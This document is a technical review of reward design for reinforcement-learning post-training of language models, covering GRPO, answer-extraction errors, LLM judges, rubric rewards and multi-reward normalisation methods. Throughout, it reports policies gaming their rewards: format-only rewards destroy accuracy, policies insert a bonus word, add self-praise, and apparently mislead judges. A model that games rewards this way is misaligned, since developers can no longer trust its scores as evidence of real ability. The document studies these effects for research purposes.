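A small experiment from June 2026 used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. The prompt asked for step-by-step working, with the final answer between a pair of tags. One reward function gave 1 for using the tags, whatever the answer. A second gave 1 if the right number appeared anywhere in the response, and a third gave 1 only if it appeared between the tags. The table shows each score on 50 held-out problems before and after training. A response counts as accurate if its last number is right.

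| Reward given for | That reward | Use of tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the tags | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Right number anywhere | 0.377 → 0.498 | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Right number between the tags | 0.100 → 0.270 | 0.417 → 0.890 | 0.265 → 0.282 |

The untrained model's accuracy varies between rows because each run sampled its own responses, and one run used different hardware. This variation gives a rough estimate of the noise.

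Training on the tags alone taught the policy to use them every time and nearly eliminated its ability to solve the problems. Accuracy fell from the equivalent of about 11 right answers in 50 to about 1. An unlucky sample can't explain the fall, because accuracy was at or below 0.060 in all five evaluations after training began. We can't tell from one run of a very small model how often this happens, or whether larger models are as fragile.

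The tag check measured one part of the objective perfectly and left out the rest. Most of the fall in accuracy happened in the first 20 steps, while the use of tags was still climbing from 0.438 to 0.968. This timing counts against the experimenter's suggestion that accuracy collapsed because the reward saturated, meaning that once nearly every response had tags, all the advantages were close to zero and nothing protected accuracy. The reward never depended on the answer, so it wouldn't have protected accuracy before saturation either.

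The reward for a right number anywhere did the reverse, raising accuracy while the tags almost disappeared. (A reward that combined tags and accuracy avoided both losses.)

### How extraction errors change the update

Exact match has to find the final answer before comparing it, and a mistake at that step gives a wrong reward. Suppose the policy answers the apple question with "3", "three", "4" and "4", and the correct answer is 3. If the program doesn't convert words to digits, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO then gives "3" an advantage of +1.73 and gives "three" the same negative advantage as the wrong answers. If both correct responses had said "three", all the rewards would be 0 and the prompt would have no effect.

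Loose rules cause false positives. If the correct answer is 3, a rule that accepts a 3 anywhere in the response gives a reward of 1 to "there are 3 people, but Jane takes none, so each sibling gets 4", even though that answer is wrong.

For the overall effect, let p be the policy's chance of a right answer, a the share of right responses that the verifier accepts, and b the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The expected reward is

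$$\mathbb{E}[r] = ap + b(1-p) = b + (a-b)\,p$$

If a and b stay fixed, the expected reward still rises with p whenever a is greater than b. Random errors therefore shrink the training signal, multiplying it by a - b, but don't change its direction. The policy still learns to answer correctly, but it needs more samples.

The June 2026 experiment measured these rates for three extraction rules. Claude Haiku 4.5, an LLM, identified the final answer in each of 500 responses, 140 of which were right. The experimenter had checked Claude on 50 other responses and agreed with it on 48. Both disagreements looked like the experimenter's mistakes.

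| Extraction rule | Right responses accepted (a) | Wrong responses accepted (b) | a - b | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right number anywhere | 96.4% | 15.8% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Last number | 91.4% | 1.4% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Number between the tags | 31.4% | 0.6% | 0.31 | 0.48 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so in large groups with the same share of right answers, the average gap in advantage between right and wrong responses is multiplied by the correlation (last column) instead of by a - b. The division therefore makes up for some of the tag rule's misses, though it gives the policy no information about which of its untagged answers were right.

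The tag rule also breaks the assumption that a is fixed. It accepts a correct response only if it has the tags, which the policy can learn to add. About 24% of tagged responses were correct before training and about 30% after. If that share had stayed at 24%, the extra tags alone would have raised the reward from 0.100 to 0.213, so roughly two thirds of the rise to 0.270 came from formatting. Accuracy by the last-number rule rose by only 0.017, a tenth of the rise in the reward. Developers may well want the tags, but they would be wrong to read this reward curve as progress in maths.

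The experimenter's most surprising claim is that the last-number rule, the extractor that agreed best with Claude's reading, produced the worst policy. The policy trained on it solved only 16 of 50 test problems (0.320), compared with 23 (0.460) for the untrained model. Claude graded these answers, and the policies always chose their most probable next token.

That difference is within sampling error. With 50 problems for each policy, the standard error of the difference is about 0.097, so the gap of 0.140 is 1.45 standard errors, and a 95% interval runs from -0.05 to 0.33. Because both policies answered the same problems, a more sensitive paired test is possible, but it would reach the usual 5% level only if the trained policy had solved at most one problem that the untrained model missed. The totals don't show whether it did. There was also only one run per reward, so the variation between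 runs is unknown. When the policies sampled their responses instead, training on the last number raised accuracy from 0.265 to 0.325, and the tag-trained policy had the lowest accuracy.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found similar errors in rule-based verifiers for maths, which seldom accept wrong answers but reject many right ones when the format varies. Model-based verifiers were more flexible, but policies could exploit them during training.

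### When the reference answer is a sentence

Better extraction doesn't help if the reference answer isn't a number. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that only 60.3% of their maths problems had a single numerical answer, the kind that rules can check. For college exam questions across many subjects, the share was 45.4%. Their maths problems come from Chinese schools, and the reference answers average 34 to 54 words depending on the school level, compared with one word in GSM8K.

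They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions of each type with several scorers. One rule gave 1 if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the response, which is looser than exact match. Another gave the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words the response and the reference share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct served as a judge, comparing the last step of the response with the reference and returning a one-word verdict.

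The researchers also trained a smaller verifier, with 7 billion parameters, to replace the 72B judge. During its own training, a 7B policy generated four responses to each of 40,000 separate questions. The judge labelled these responses, and the researchers trained the verifier on the resulting 160,000 labels. Because the policy was improving as it trained, the responses varied in quality, and some were badly formatted.

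Both model-based scorers could return either a verdict (1 or 0) or a soft score, which is the probability the model gave to a positive verdict. If the verifier gives a 70% probability that an answer matches, the soft score is 0.7. A verdict sampled from the same verifier would be 1 in 70% of samples and 0 in the rest, so its average is also 0.7. The soft score therefore removes the randomness of sampling without changing the average reward.

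These are the percentages of test questions that each policy got right after training with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

| Reward | Maths | Multi-subject |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Reference appears in response | 58.5 | 26.3 |
| Word overlap | 44.6 | 16.6 |
| 72B judge, verdict | 61.6 | 28.4 |
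| 72B judge, soft score | 62.4 | 30.6 |
| 7B verifier, verdict | 63.0 | 28.1 |
| 7B verifier, soft score | 62.9 | 30.0 |

The policy learned almost nothing from the word-overlap reward because word overlap can score a wrong answer above a right one. In the apple problem, the reference is "3 apples". The correct response "Each sibling and Jane gets 3 apples" shares two of seven distinct words with it and scores 0.29, while the wrong response "4 apples" shares one of three and scores 0.33.

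Soft scores made little difference in maths, where the verifiers were probably already confident. On the multi-subject questions, they helped by about 2 points in the table and by almost 4 with the algorithm REINFORCE. With a variant called REINFORCE++, they made no difference or did slightly worse. These results are weak evidence for soft scores in general.

Su and colleagues' comparison between rules and models is flawed because they graded every policy with the 72B judge, which had also been used to train some of the policies and the 7B verifier. Only the policies trained on rules were graded by a model that had no part in their training. The judge's verdicts agreed closely with those of GPT-4o (a kappa above 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so they weren't arbitrary. But the policies trained on model rewards scored only 2 to 5 points higher than those trained on the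 better rule, and some of that lead could come from learning to give answers this judge favors.

The gap grew much wider when training continued on more data. With 100,000 questions, the policy trained on the 7B verifier's verdicts reached 65.0% in maths and 35.0% across subjects. Under the rule, maths accuracy peaked at 63.1% with 60,000 questions and then dropped to 51.7%. Multi-subject accuracy fell from 26.2% with 20,000 questions to 16.9% with 100,000, barely above the starting model. This is possibly because the rule accepts any response containing the reference, so a policy can earn the reward by mentioning several candidate answers. The judge is given only the last step and wouldn't accept such a response. Whatever the cause, accuracy rose and then fell under a reward that used no learned model, a pattern also seen with learned reward models.

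### Easy and hard answers in competition maths

In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison at Meta. They trained a Qwen3 policy with 1.7 billion parameters on two sets of 3,000 maths problems. Math-Verify, a program that tests whether two expressions are equal, could check the answers in one set but couldn't reliably check those in the other, for example because the answer was a complicated expression. They tested the policies on five maths competitions whose answers are easy to check, so the test didn't depend on the judges used in training.

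Their main judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasoned before marking each response right or wrong. They had trained it on the policy's own responses, with labels from the larger gpt-oss-120b. The judge received the reference answer only in some runs. The table shows average accuracy after training. The starting model scored 35.2%.

| Scorer | Reference answer | Trained on easy-to-check problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
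|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Yes | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Trained 32B judge | Yes | 40.9 | 43.2 |
| Trained 32B judge | No | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | No | 37.3 | 36.0 |

Training with the judge that had a reference answer gave results only 1.2 points higher than training with the program on the easy problems, but 7.6 points higher on the hard ones, where the policy learned almost nothing from the program's scores. False negatives would have this effect, because correct answers that the program can't recognise get no reward.

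The judge read the whole solution and could mark down faulty reasoning, so it was more than a better answer checker. It was also about 19 times the size of the policy and had seen labelled examples of that policy's mistakes. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that only compared final answers, without reasoning, reached 37.7% on the hard problems. The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model, judging its own copy with access to the reference answer, reached 40.7%, so size wasn't the only factor. Whitehouse and colleagues are arguing for judges as a general replacement for other scorers, and they chose the comparisons. Still, the gap nearly vanishes on easy problems, which makes it hard to attribute the result to a badly tuned baseline.

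The judges' error rates fit the formula for random errors surprisingly well. On held-out responses, the trained judge was right 92% of the time with a reference answer and 81% without. If half of those responses were correct, a - b was 0.85 with the reference answer and 0.62 without. Both judges produced equally good policies, as expected if errors only slow learning and training runs long enough. Without the reference answer, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge was right only 57% of the time, which makes a - b about 0.13. It still raised the policy's accuracy from 35.2% to 38.8%.

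That last result needs a control run with random rewards to distinguish two explanations. A judge barely better than chance might have helped because its slight edge over chance added up, or because almost any training helps this model. The question is open for Qwen models in particular, and the results from Su and from the June 2026 experiment also come from Qwen policies. But Whitehouse and colleagues report similar conclusions for an 8-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama.

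### Different reward models, different policies

For open-ended requests, developers choose among learned scorers. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write out a plan before it answers, with a reward model scoring only the answer. They first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 responses with written plans from Google's Gemini, then trained it with GRPO on about 7,500 requests from real users. In one comparison, they changed only the reward model, using three built on the same Llama base.

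| Reward model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after imitation) | -1.6 | 29.7 | 75.1 | 61.1 |
| ArmoRM | -5.9 | 43.3 | 63.3 | 54.6 |
| Skywork, first version | 38.1 | 52.3 | 80.9 | 61.7 |
| Skywork, second version | 40.9 | 53.2 | 80.4 | 47.7 |

LLM judges produce the first three sets of scores. WildBench compares each response with one from GPT-4 on a scale from -100 to 100, using a checklist written for each prompt. AlpacaEval 2 gives a length-adjusted win rate against an older GPT-4. MMLU-Redux consists of knowledge questions with fixed answers.

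The win rate of the policy trained with ArmoRM rose by almost 14 points on AlpacaEval 2, but the policy lost 4 points on WildBench and 12 in creative writing. Whether it counts as a success depends on which of these results a developer looks at.

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a strong reward model can improve chat while maintaining performance elsewhere, but training with the second Skywork model cut the MMLU-Redux score by 13 points, twice the loss under ArmoRM. It raised scores on two other benchmarks, one for rare facts and one for following precise instructions. The gains in chat are so large that an average across all the benchmarks hides the MMLU-Redux loss.

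Whitehouse and colleagues also found that different reward models affected the same policy differently. Training their small Qwen3 policy on chat prompts with Athene-RM-8B raised its win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 6.9% to 15.8% in creative writing, but lowered it from 6.4% to 4.3% on hard prompts. Training with Skywork's second reward model changed both win rates much less, to 8.4% and 6.0%.

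These comparisons show that reward models matter, but not which feature of a reward model caused which change. To isolate one feature, Bhaskar and colleagues introduced a deliberate error, a bonus of 6.81 (half a standard deviation of the reward) for any response containing the word "absolutely". The share of the planning policy's responses containing the word rose from 1% before training to 15% after 40 steps and 96% after 70. For a policy that answered without planning, the share rose more slowly, from 3% before training to 19% after 70 steps and 95% after 100. The bonus was modest, and a policy could still gain more reward by writing better answers, but adding the word was easy and always earned the bonus.

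Ordinary reward models have unplanned bonuses of the same kind. With the unmodified Skywork reward, the planning policy's responses grew by 170 words on average. The share ending with an offer meant to keep the user talking rose by 23 percentage points, and the share containing self-praise ("Here is a comprehensive response") rose by 22 points. Some users may want longer answers, but they are unlikely to want the self-praise.

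### Reference overlap and checklists

Bhaskar and colleagues also compared their models with released models that other teams had trained on different kinds of reward. One of these rewards was BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a response shares with a reference response. The BLEU-trained Llama model averaged 11.6 across three chat benchmarks and creative writing, while Bhaskar and colleagues' model, trained from the same starting model, averaged 24.0. However, their model also planned before answering. A version without planning averaged 19.3, so planning accounts for more than a third of the gap. The teams also used different training prompts, which could account for more of it.

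The comparison with a checklist reward is even less controlled. The model trained with the checklist, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 32.1, while the one trained with a reward model averaged 48.3. But the latter had already reached 33.6 after the imitation stage, before any reinforcement learning. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* reached the opposite conclusion from its own experiments. Each team may have tuned its own method better than the other's, and only a comparison using the same training recipe could resolve the disagreement.

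### Rubric rewards

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, combine a judge's yes-or-no verdicts on a rubric's criteria as

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where z is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if not, and w is the weight of that criterion. Weights can be negative, for faults. The rude note to the neighbour scored 4 out of 6 on its rubric. Adding a criterion of "insults the neighbour" with weight -3 lowers its reward from 0.67 to 0.17 and leaves the friendly note at 1.

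With ordinary GRPO, every word of the rude note still gets the same advantage, including the good request to turn the music down. Zhang and colleagues try to direct the reward to the words responsible for it. For each criterion that the response meets, they calculate how sensitive the judge's verdict is to each token. This takes one backward pass through the judge, the same computation that training uses to find gradients. They convert the sensitivities into shares that add up to 1 and divide the criterion's reward among the tokens accordingly, so the response's total reward stays the same.

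Giving tokens different amounts of credit improved the results on held-out questions. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 68.9 on ResearchQA, a set of academic questions with rubrics, compared with 65.9 when every token got the same credit. The judge during training was a frozen copy of the starting policy, and a larger model from a different family graded the test. But the test questions come with the same kind of criteria as the training questions, so a fault those criteria don't cover would not lower the score in training or on the test. The experiment compares only two ways of using a rubric, so it doesn't show whether a rubric is better than a reward model or a program.

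### The arguments for checkable and learned rewards

Supporters of checkable rewards argue that a policy should earn a reward only when its response is verifiably correct, because a learned scorer can always make errors that training will exploit. Results on precise instructions support this argument. IFEval is a benchmark of simple requests with constraints that a few lines of code can check, such as "do not use commas". Bhaskar and colleagues' planning version of Llama-3.1-8B followed 56.0% of these instructions before GRPO with the Skywork reward model and 36.4% after. IFEval scores fell in seven of their eight GRPO runs across two model families. They attribute the drops to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether a response obeyed such an instruction.

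The argument is weaker as a claim that programmed scorers are safe from reward hacking. Replacing a learned scorer with a program removes the learned scorer's errors, but what the program checks can still differ from what developers want. The tag reward was fully checkable, yet training on it ruined the policy's maths. Under Su's rule, multi-subject accuracy fell as the training data grew, and maths accuracy rose at first and then fell.

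Whitehouse and colleagues defend learned rewards by arguing that reference answers are often hard to obtain or verify, and that a judge can reason about a response in any domain. Their competition results are the best evidence for this, because training with the judge gave better results on problems with checkable answers that the judge hadn't graded in training. Gains in chat are less certain, because other LLMs grade them and Liu's judge-trained policies misled both the gold judge and GPT-4.1. Human judgments give some support. When people ranked responses to 50 prompts blind, they preferred Bhaskar's planning policy to the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 60% of the time, although a sample that small can't rule out a tie.

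Learned and checkable rewards may also be poor substitutes for each other. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the same planning model either on chat with the reward model or on maths with a verifier, so the prompts changed along with the scorer.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after imitation) | 18.8 | 29.7 | -1.6 |
| Chat, with the reward model | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
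| Maths, with the verifier | 24.7 | 28.5 | -1.8 |

Training on either reward improved performance in that reward's domain and barely changed performance in the other. A developer who wants both improvements therefore has to train on both rewards.

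## Experiments that train on several rewards at once

The simplest way to train on two rewards is to add them. Suppose a developer adds an exact-match score of 0 or 1 to an LLM judge's grade from 0 to 9. A wrong answer graded 7 totals 7 and a right answer graded 5 totals 6, so training favours the wrong answer. Dividing the grade by 10 before adding changes the totals to 0.7 and 1.5, and training then favours the right answer.

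In the raw sum, one extra grade point makes up for a wrong answer. After the division it would take ten, and the scale runs only from 0 to 9, so no grade can outweigh correctness. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu et al., 2026) divides a judge's 0 to 10 score by 10 so that it doesn't dominate a rubric score and a programmed check. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing et al., 2026) weights seven rewards for code so that correctness always comes first. A properly formatted program that passes every test earns at least 1.00, and a program that fails any test earns at most 0.70, however closely it resembles the reference solution.

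Two scores on the same range can still have different influence on training, because influence depends on how much each score varies among responses to the same prompt. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes each reward as its mean plus its standard deviation σ times a standardised score. GRPO subtracts the means, so adding raw rewards weights each standardised score by its σ. If half the responses are right, exact match has a σ of 0.5, and a judge whose scores have a σ of 0.05 has a tenth of its influence. If the policy always gets the prompt right, exact match has a σ of 0 and the judge alone determines the update. Each reward's share of the update therefore varies between prompts, even though a one-point difference in either raw reward always counts equally in the sum.

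### Dividing by the group's spread

GRPO adds the rewards and then standardises the totals within each group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, work through the smallest case, with two binary rewards and two responses. Totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all become advantages of (-0.71, 0.71). A response that beats the other on both rewards therefore gets no more credit than one that beats it on a single reward. (The advantages are 0.71 instead of 1 because NVIDIA's version divides by G - 1, not G, when it calculates the variance.)

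The same thing happens in larger groups. If a judge scores four responses 0.700, 0.701, 0.699 and 0.700, the advantages are 0, +1.41, -1.41 and 0. Scores of 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 give the same advantages. If the judge's score for a single response varies by 0.001 from one grading to the next, the first group's update may be entirely noise, even though its advantages are as large as the second group's. Training code usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this makes little difference unless the constant is about as large as the standard deviation of the scores, here 0.0007.

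*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that no longer dividing by the standard deviation improved training on dense, noisy rewards but made little difference in maths, where the reward was binary and free of noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates how much the division matters for binary rewards. In a group of eight responses, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5 unless all eight get the same reward, so the division changes the relative weight of such prompts by a factor of at most 1.51. The factor can be larger for fractional rewards. The paper also considers a recommendation task where the reward is the share of 40 people who named an item. In the worst case, which the paper says is not typical, a hit on an item that one person named gets the same advantage as a hit on an item that all 40 named.

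The division can also distort a reward whose exact values matter. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting the probability they actually believe. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a forecasting model on two such rules, with and without the division. The model picked the right outcome about as often either way, but with the division it reported probabilities that were too extreme.

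Conflicting rewards can make small differences look large as well. Suppose two responses are right but long, two are wrong but short, and the reward is 1 for being right and 0.98 for being short. The totals are 1, 1, 0.98 and 0.98. Because the two rewards nearly cancel, the standard deviation is only 0.01, and dividing by it turns a gap of 0.02 into advantages of +1 and -1. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) lists this effect among the causes of unstable training with summed rewards.

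A judge that gives every response in a group the same grade has no effect on the advantages, because it raises each total and the mean by the same amount. This often happens. For example, policies trained against non-reasoning judges came to earn the maximum grade of 9. Shortly before the grades become identical, the judge can still have a large effect. If four responses have the same exact-match score and the judge grades them 9, 9, 9 and 8, the last one gets an advantage of -1.73, the same as one wrong answer would get in a group with three right ones.

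### GDPO

Liu and colleagues propose standardising each reward separately before adding. Their method is called Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). For reward k and response i it computes

$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}, \qquad A_i = \sum_k w_k A_{k,i}$$

and then standardises the sums A across the whole batch of prompts, so that updates don't grow as developers add rewards. In the smallest case, before the batch step, a response that wins on one reward gets 0.71 and a response that wins on both gets 1.41. The batch step preserves that difference because it divides every group by the same number. Some of NVIDIA's runs failed to converge without it, and *C-MORAL* (2026), which applies GDPO to the design of molecules, also found it important for stable training.

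The experiments compare GDPO with GRPO applied to summed rewards in three domains. In tool calling, small Qwen2.5 models learned to write function calls, with one reward of 0 or 1 for format and another from -3 to 3 for choosing the right functions and arguments. In maths, the rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. In coding, the rewards were the share of tests passed, a length reward given only to programs that passed every test, and 1 for running without errors. The table gives selected results as percentages.

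| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| AIME maths, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME maths, 7 billion | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| CodeContests, 7 billion | Tests passed | 47.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
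| | Over the length limit | 83.0 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
| | Programs with errors | 29.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

GDPO's advantage is clearest on the easier objective, limiting answer length. Across three models and five maths benchmarks, it produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons, but it was more accurate in only 10, less accurate in 4 and equally accurate in 1. On AIME, a hard maths competition, both methods made all three models less accurate than before training, though accuracy fell less with GDPO. The tool-calling figures are the most reliable because they are averages of five runs.

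Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without the division in tool calling. Accuracy was 29.3%, close to ordinary GRPO's, but 0% of the responses had the correct format. Both versions of GRPO add the rewards in the same way, so they rank the responses in each group identically, but they give prompts different weights. When four responses have equal correctness and differ only in format, the division makes their advantages as large as any other group's. Without it, such a group has a spread of at most 0.5, compared with up to 3 for groups that differ in correctness. So although the division magnifies noise, it can also give a small but real reward enough influence to be learned. Neither baseline rescales the correctness reward to the format reward's range, so the comparison doesn't show whether that much simpler change would have closed the gap.

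### What unit spread costs

Liu and colleagues count how many distinct advantage values each method can produce, and they treat a higher count as a richer signal. Adding random noise to the rewards would also raise the count, so a higher count alone does not show that the signal is richer. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which applies GDPO to judge scores for image captions, proves that summing rewards makes any two responses with the same total indistinguishable, whatever their individual rewards. This is a fault only if the developer chose the wrong weights, because the weights define which combinations of rewards are equally good, and equally good responses should get equal advantages.

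In one of NVIDIA's examples, GDPO with equal weights gives every response an advantage of zero, as GRPO does, although Liu and colleagues say it would not. The three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each totals 1 and its GRPO advantage is zero. GDPO standardises each reward before adding them, which gives (0.58, 0.58, -1.15) and (-0.58, -0.58, 1.15), and these also sum to zero for each response.

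Scaling each reward to the same spread can rank a wrong response above a right one. Suppose exact match gives four responses 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a judge scores them 0.700, 0.699, 0.701 and 0.700. Adding the raw rewards gives 1.700, 1.699, 0.701 and 0.700, which puts both right responses far ahead. GDPO standardises exact match to +1, +1, -1 and -1 and the judge's scores to 0, -1.41, +1.41 and 0. The sums are then 1, -0.41, 0.41 and -1, so the wrong third response scores higher than the right second one because of a 0.002 difference in the judge's scores. To prevent this, the developer would have to set the judge's weight below 0.71, and the safe weight differs between groups.

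GDPO fixes each varying reward's influence within a group and lets the exchange rate change from prompt to prompt, which is the reverse of what summing does. For binary rewards, the exchange rate has a simple form. If the policy earns a reward with probability p, then in large groups the division multiplies the value of a small gain in p by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

which is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1% or 99%. A one-point improvement in a reward that the policy almost never earns, or almost always earns, counts five times as much as a one-point improvement in a reward it earns half the time.

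Suppose a group of 16 responses has one that is right but long, eight that are wrong but short, and seven that are wrong and long. With summed rewards, the right answer and the short ones all total 1 and get the same advantage. GDPO gives the right answer an advantage of 2.87 (3.87 for correctness and -1 for length) and each short one 0.74. A developer who cares most about correctness would want this, unless the verifier accepted the answer by mistake, in which case GDPO magnifies the error.

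Now suppose the policy has learned to be brief, and 15 of the 16 responses are short. Eight are correct, including the long one. The long response gets +1 for correctness and -3.87 for length, a total of -2.87, while each short wrong response totals -0.74. If the two rewards were summed before normalization, the long correct response and the short wrong ones would tie.

### Replies and rivals

In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba trained Qwen models on maths with a length limit and on tool calling, with equal weights for the two objectives. Their baselines include GDPO. The table gives average accuracy.

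| Method | Maths, 4 billion | Maths, 8 billion | Tools, 3 billion | Tools, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8 | 33.3 | 36.1 | 47.8 |
| Sum, then standardise | 39.0 | 46.3 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| Standardise, then sum | 38.8 | 45.4 | 53.5 | 44.3 |
| GDPO | 13.4 | 14.7 | 52.7 | 60.1 |
| DVAO | 42.2 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 63.0 |

In maths, the GDPO-trained models kept to the length limit in about 98% and 100% of their responses but were less accurate than before training. The row above counts against the magnified length reward as the cause. It shows that "standardise, then sum", which is GDPO without the batch step as Jiang and colleagues describe the methods, did nearly as well as summing. The collapse must come from the batch step or from something in how they ran GDPO. One possibility is that, in most groups, all the responses eventually got the same reward, so their advantages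 were zero. If only 4% of groups still have advantages with a spread of 1, the spread across the batch is 0.2, and the batch step multiplies the remaining advantages by 5. NVIDIA's maths runs used dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts whose responses all get the same reward, and this would have limited the problem. Neither paper tests this explanation. On tools with the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell without the batch step and rose by 12 points with it.

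DVAO weights each standardised reward by its spread. The spreads then cancel, which leaves

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k \big(r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\sum_k w_k\, \sigma_k}$$

The numerator is the ordinary weighted sum, so DVAO ranks the responses in a group as summing does and restores the developer's exchange rate. Only the denominator differs from GRPO's. For the two right but long and two wrong but short responses, GRPO divides by 0.01 and gets advantages of ±1, while DVAO divides by 0.99 and gets ±0.01.

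Hu and colleagues also keep the weighted sum and change only the denominator. The variance of a total is the sum of all the covariances between the rewards, so the reward with the largest scale dominates the variance. In their example, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of it. They replace each covariance with a correlation, which doesn't depend on scale. With a single reward, the denominator becomes 1, so the method reduces to GRPO without the division. When two rewards move in exact opposition, their correlations add up to zero, and the advantages can become very large unless something else in the code limits them.

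In their coding experiments, CorrGRPO beat both GDPO and GRPO at every model size. GDPO and GRPO were almost level on average for the three smaller Qwen models, and GDPO led GRPO by 1.6 points for the largest, a 7-billion-parameter model. On the LeetCode test set, the largest model solved 55 of 228 problems after CorrGRPO, 37 after GDPO and 36 after GRPO. The best method in each of these two papers ranks responses in the same order as summing does, so its lead over summing must come from how much weight each group gets, not from finer distinctions within a group. However, each team was testing its own method, and NVIDIA's results suggest the opposite.

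*Two is better than one* (2026) supports GDPO's order of operations, which is to standardise each reward before adding them. It trained a small Qwen model without reference answers, using agreement among responses and the model's own certainty as rewards. Accuracy stayed at its peak with GDPO's order but drifted down when the researchers added the rewards first. Another alternative, GOPO, keeps only the rank of each response. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the rationale is that reward models learn from pairwise choices, so only the ordering of their scores can be trusted. Ranking solves the problem of outliers but not noise, because four scores that differ by 0.001 get the same ranks as four that differ by 0.4. Treating nearly equal scores as ties would avoid this.

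### When one objective is easier

In NVIDIA's maths runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached almost the maximum length reward within about 100 steps under both methods, while its correctness fell. Liu and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, giving length less weight, by training the 7-billion-parameter model with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 while keeping the correctness weight at 1. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and didn't always increase it. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

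One reason is that GRPO's standardisation can cancel the length weight. On a hard problem, all the responses in a group may be wrong, so that only their length rewards differ. If two of four are short and the length weight is w, the total rewards are w, w, 0 and 0. GRPO turns these into +1, +1, -1 and -1 for any positive w, so the weight has no effect on the prompts where the policy most needs to improve its answers. GDPO applies the weight after standardising, which preserves it relative to other groups in the batch. The other reason, which applies to both methods, is that a policy can learn to write less in a few dozen steps but learns to solve harder problems slowly. Lowering the length weight slows the shortening of responses but doesn't help the policy solve harder problems sooner.

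Liu and colleagues had more success when they paid for brevity only if the answer was right:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response is short and correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A short right answer now totals 2, a long right answer 1, and any wrong answer 0. If every response in a group is wrong, all the rewards are zero and nothing pushes the policy to write less. For the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, the change had these effects:

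| Length reward | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: over limit | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to every short response | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Paid only to right ones | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With GDPO, the model was now more accurate than the 55.4% it scored before training. The simplest explanation is that hard problems need long answers and the new reward allows more of them. The weights also began to work as intended, since lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of overlong answers.

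A threshold works well when the harder reward is a reliable yes or no. With a graded score, a small difference near the threshold can change the total reward sharply. Bai and colleagues cap a reward model's score at the rubric score whenever the rubric score is below 0.5. A response with 0.49 on the rubric and 0.90 from the reward model then totals 0.98, while one with 0.50 and 0.90 totals 1.40, so noise of 0.01 in the judge's rubric score can change the total by 0.42. The rule does serve its purpose, which is to prevent fluency from making up for a missed essential requirement.

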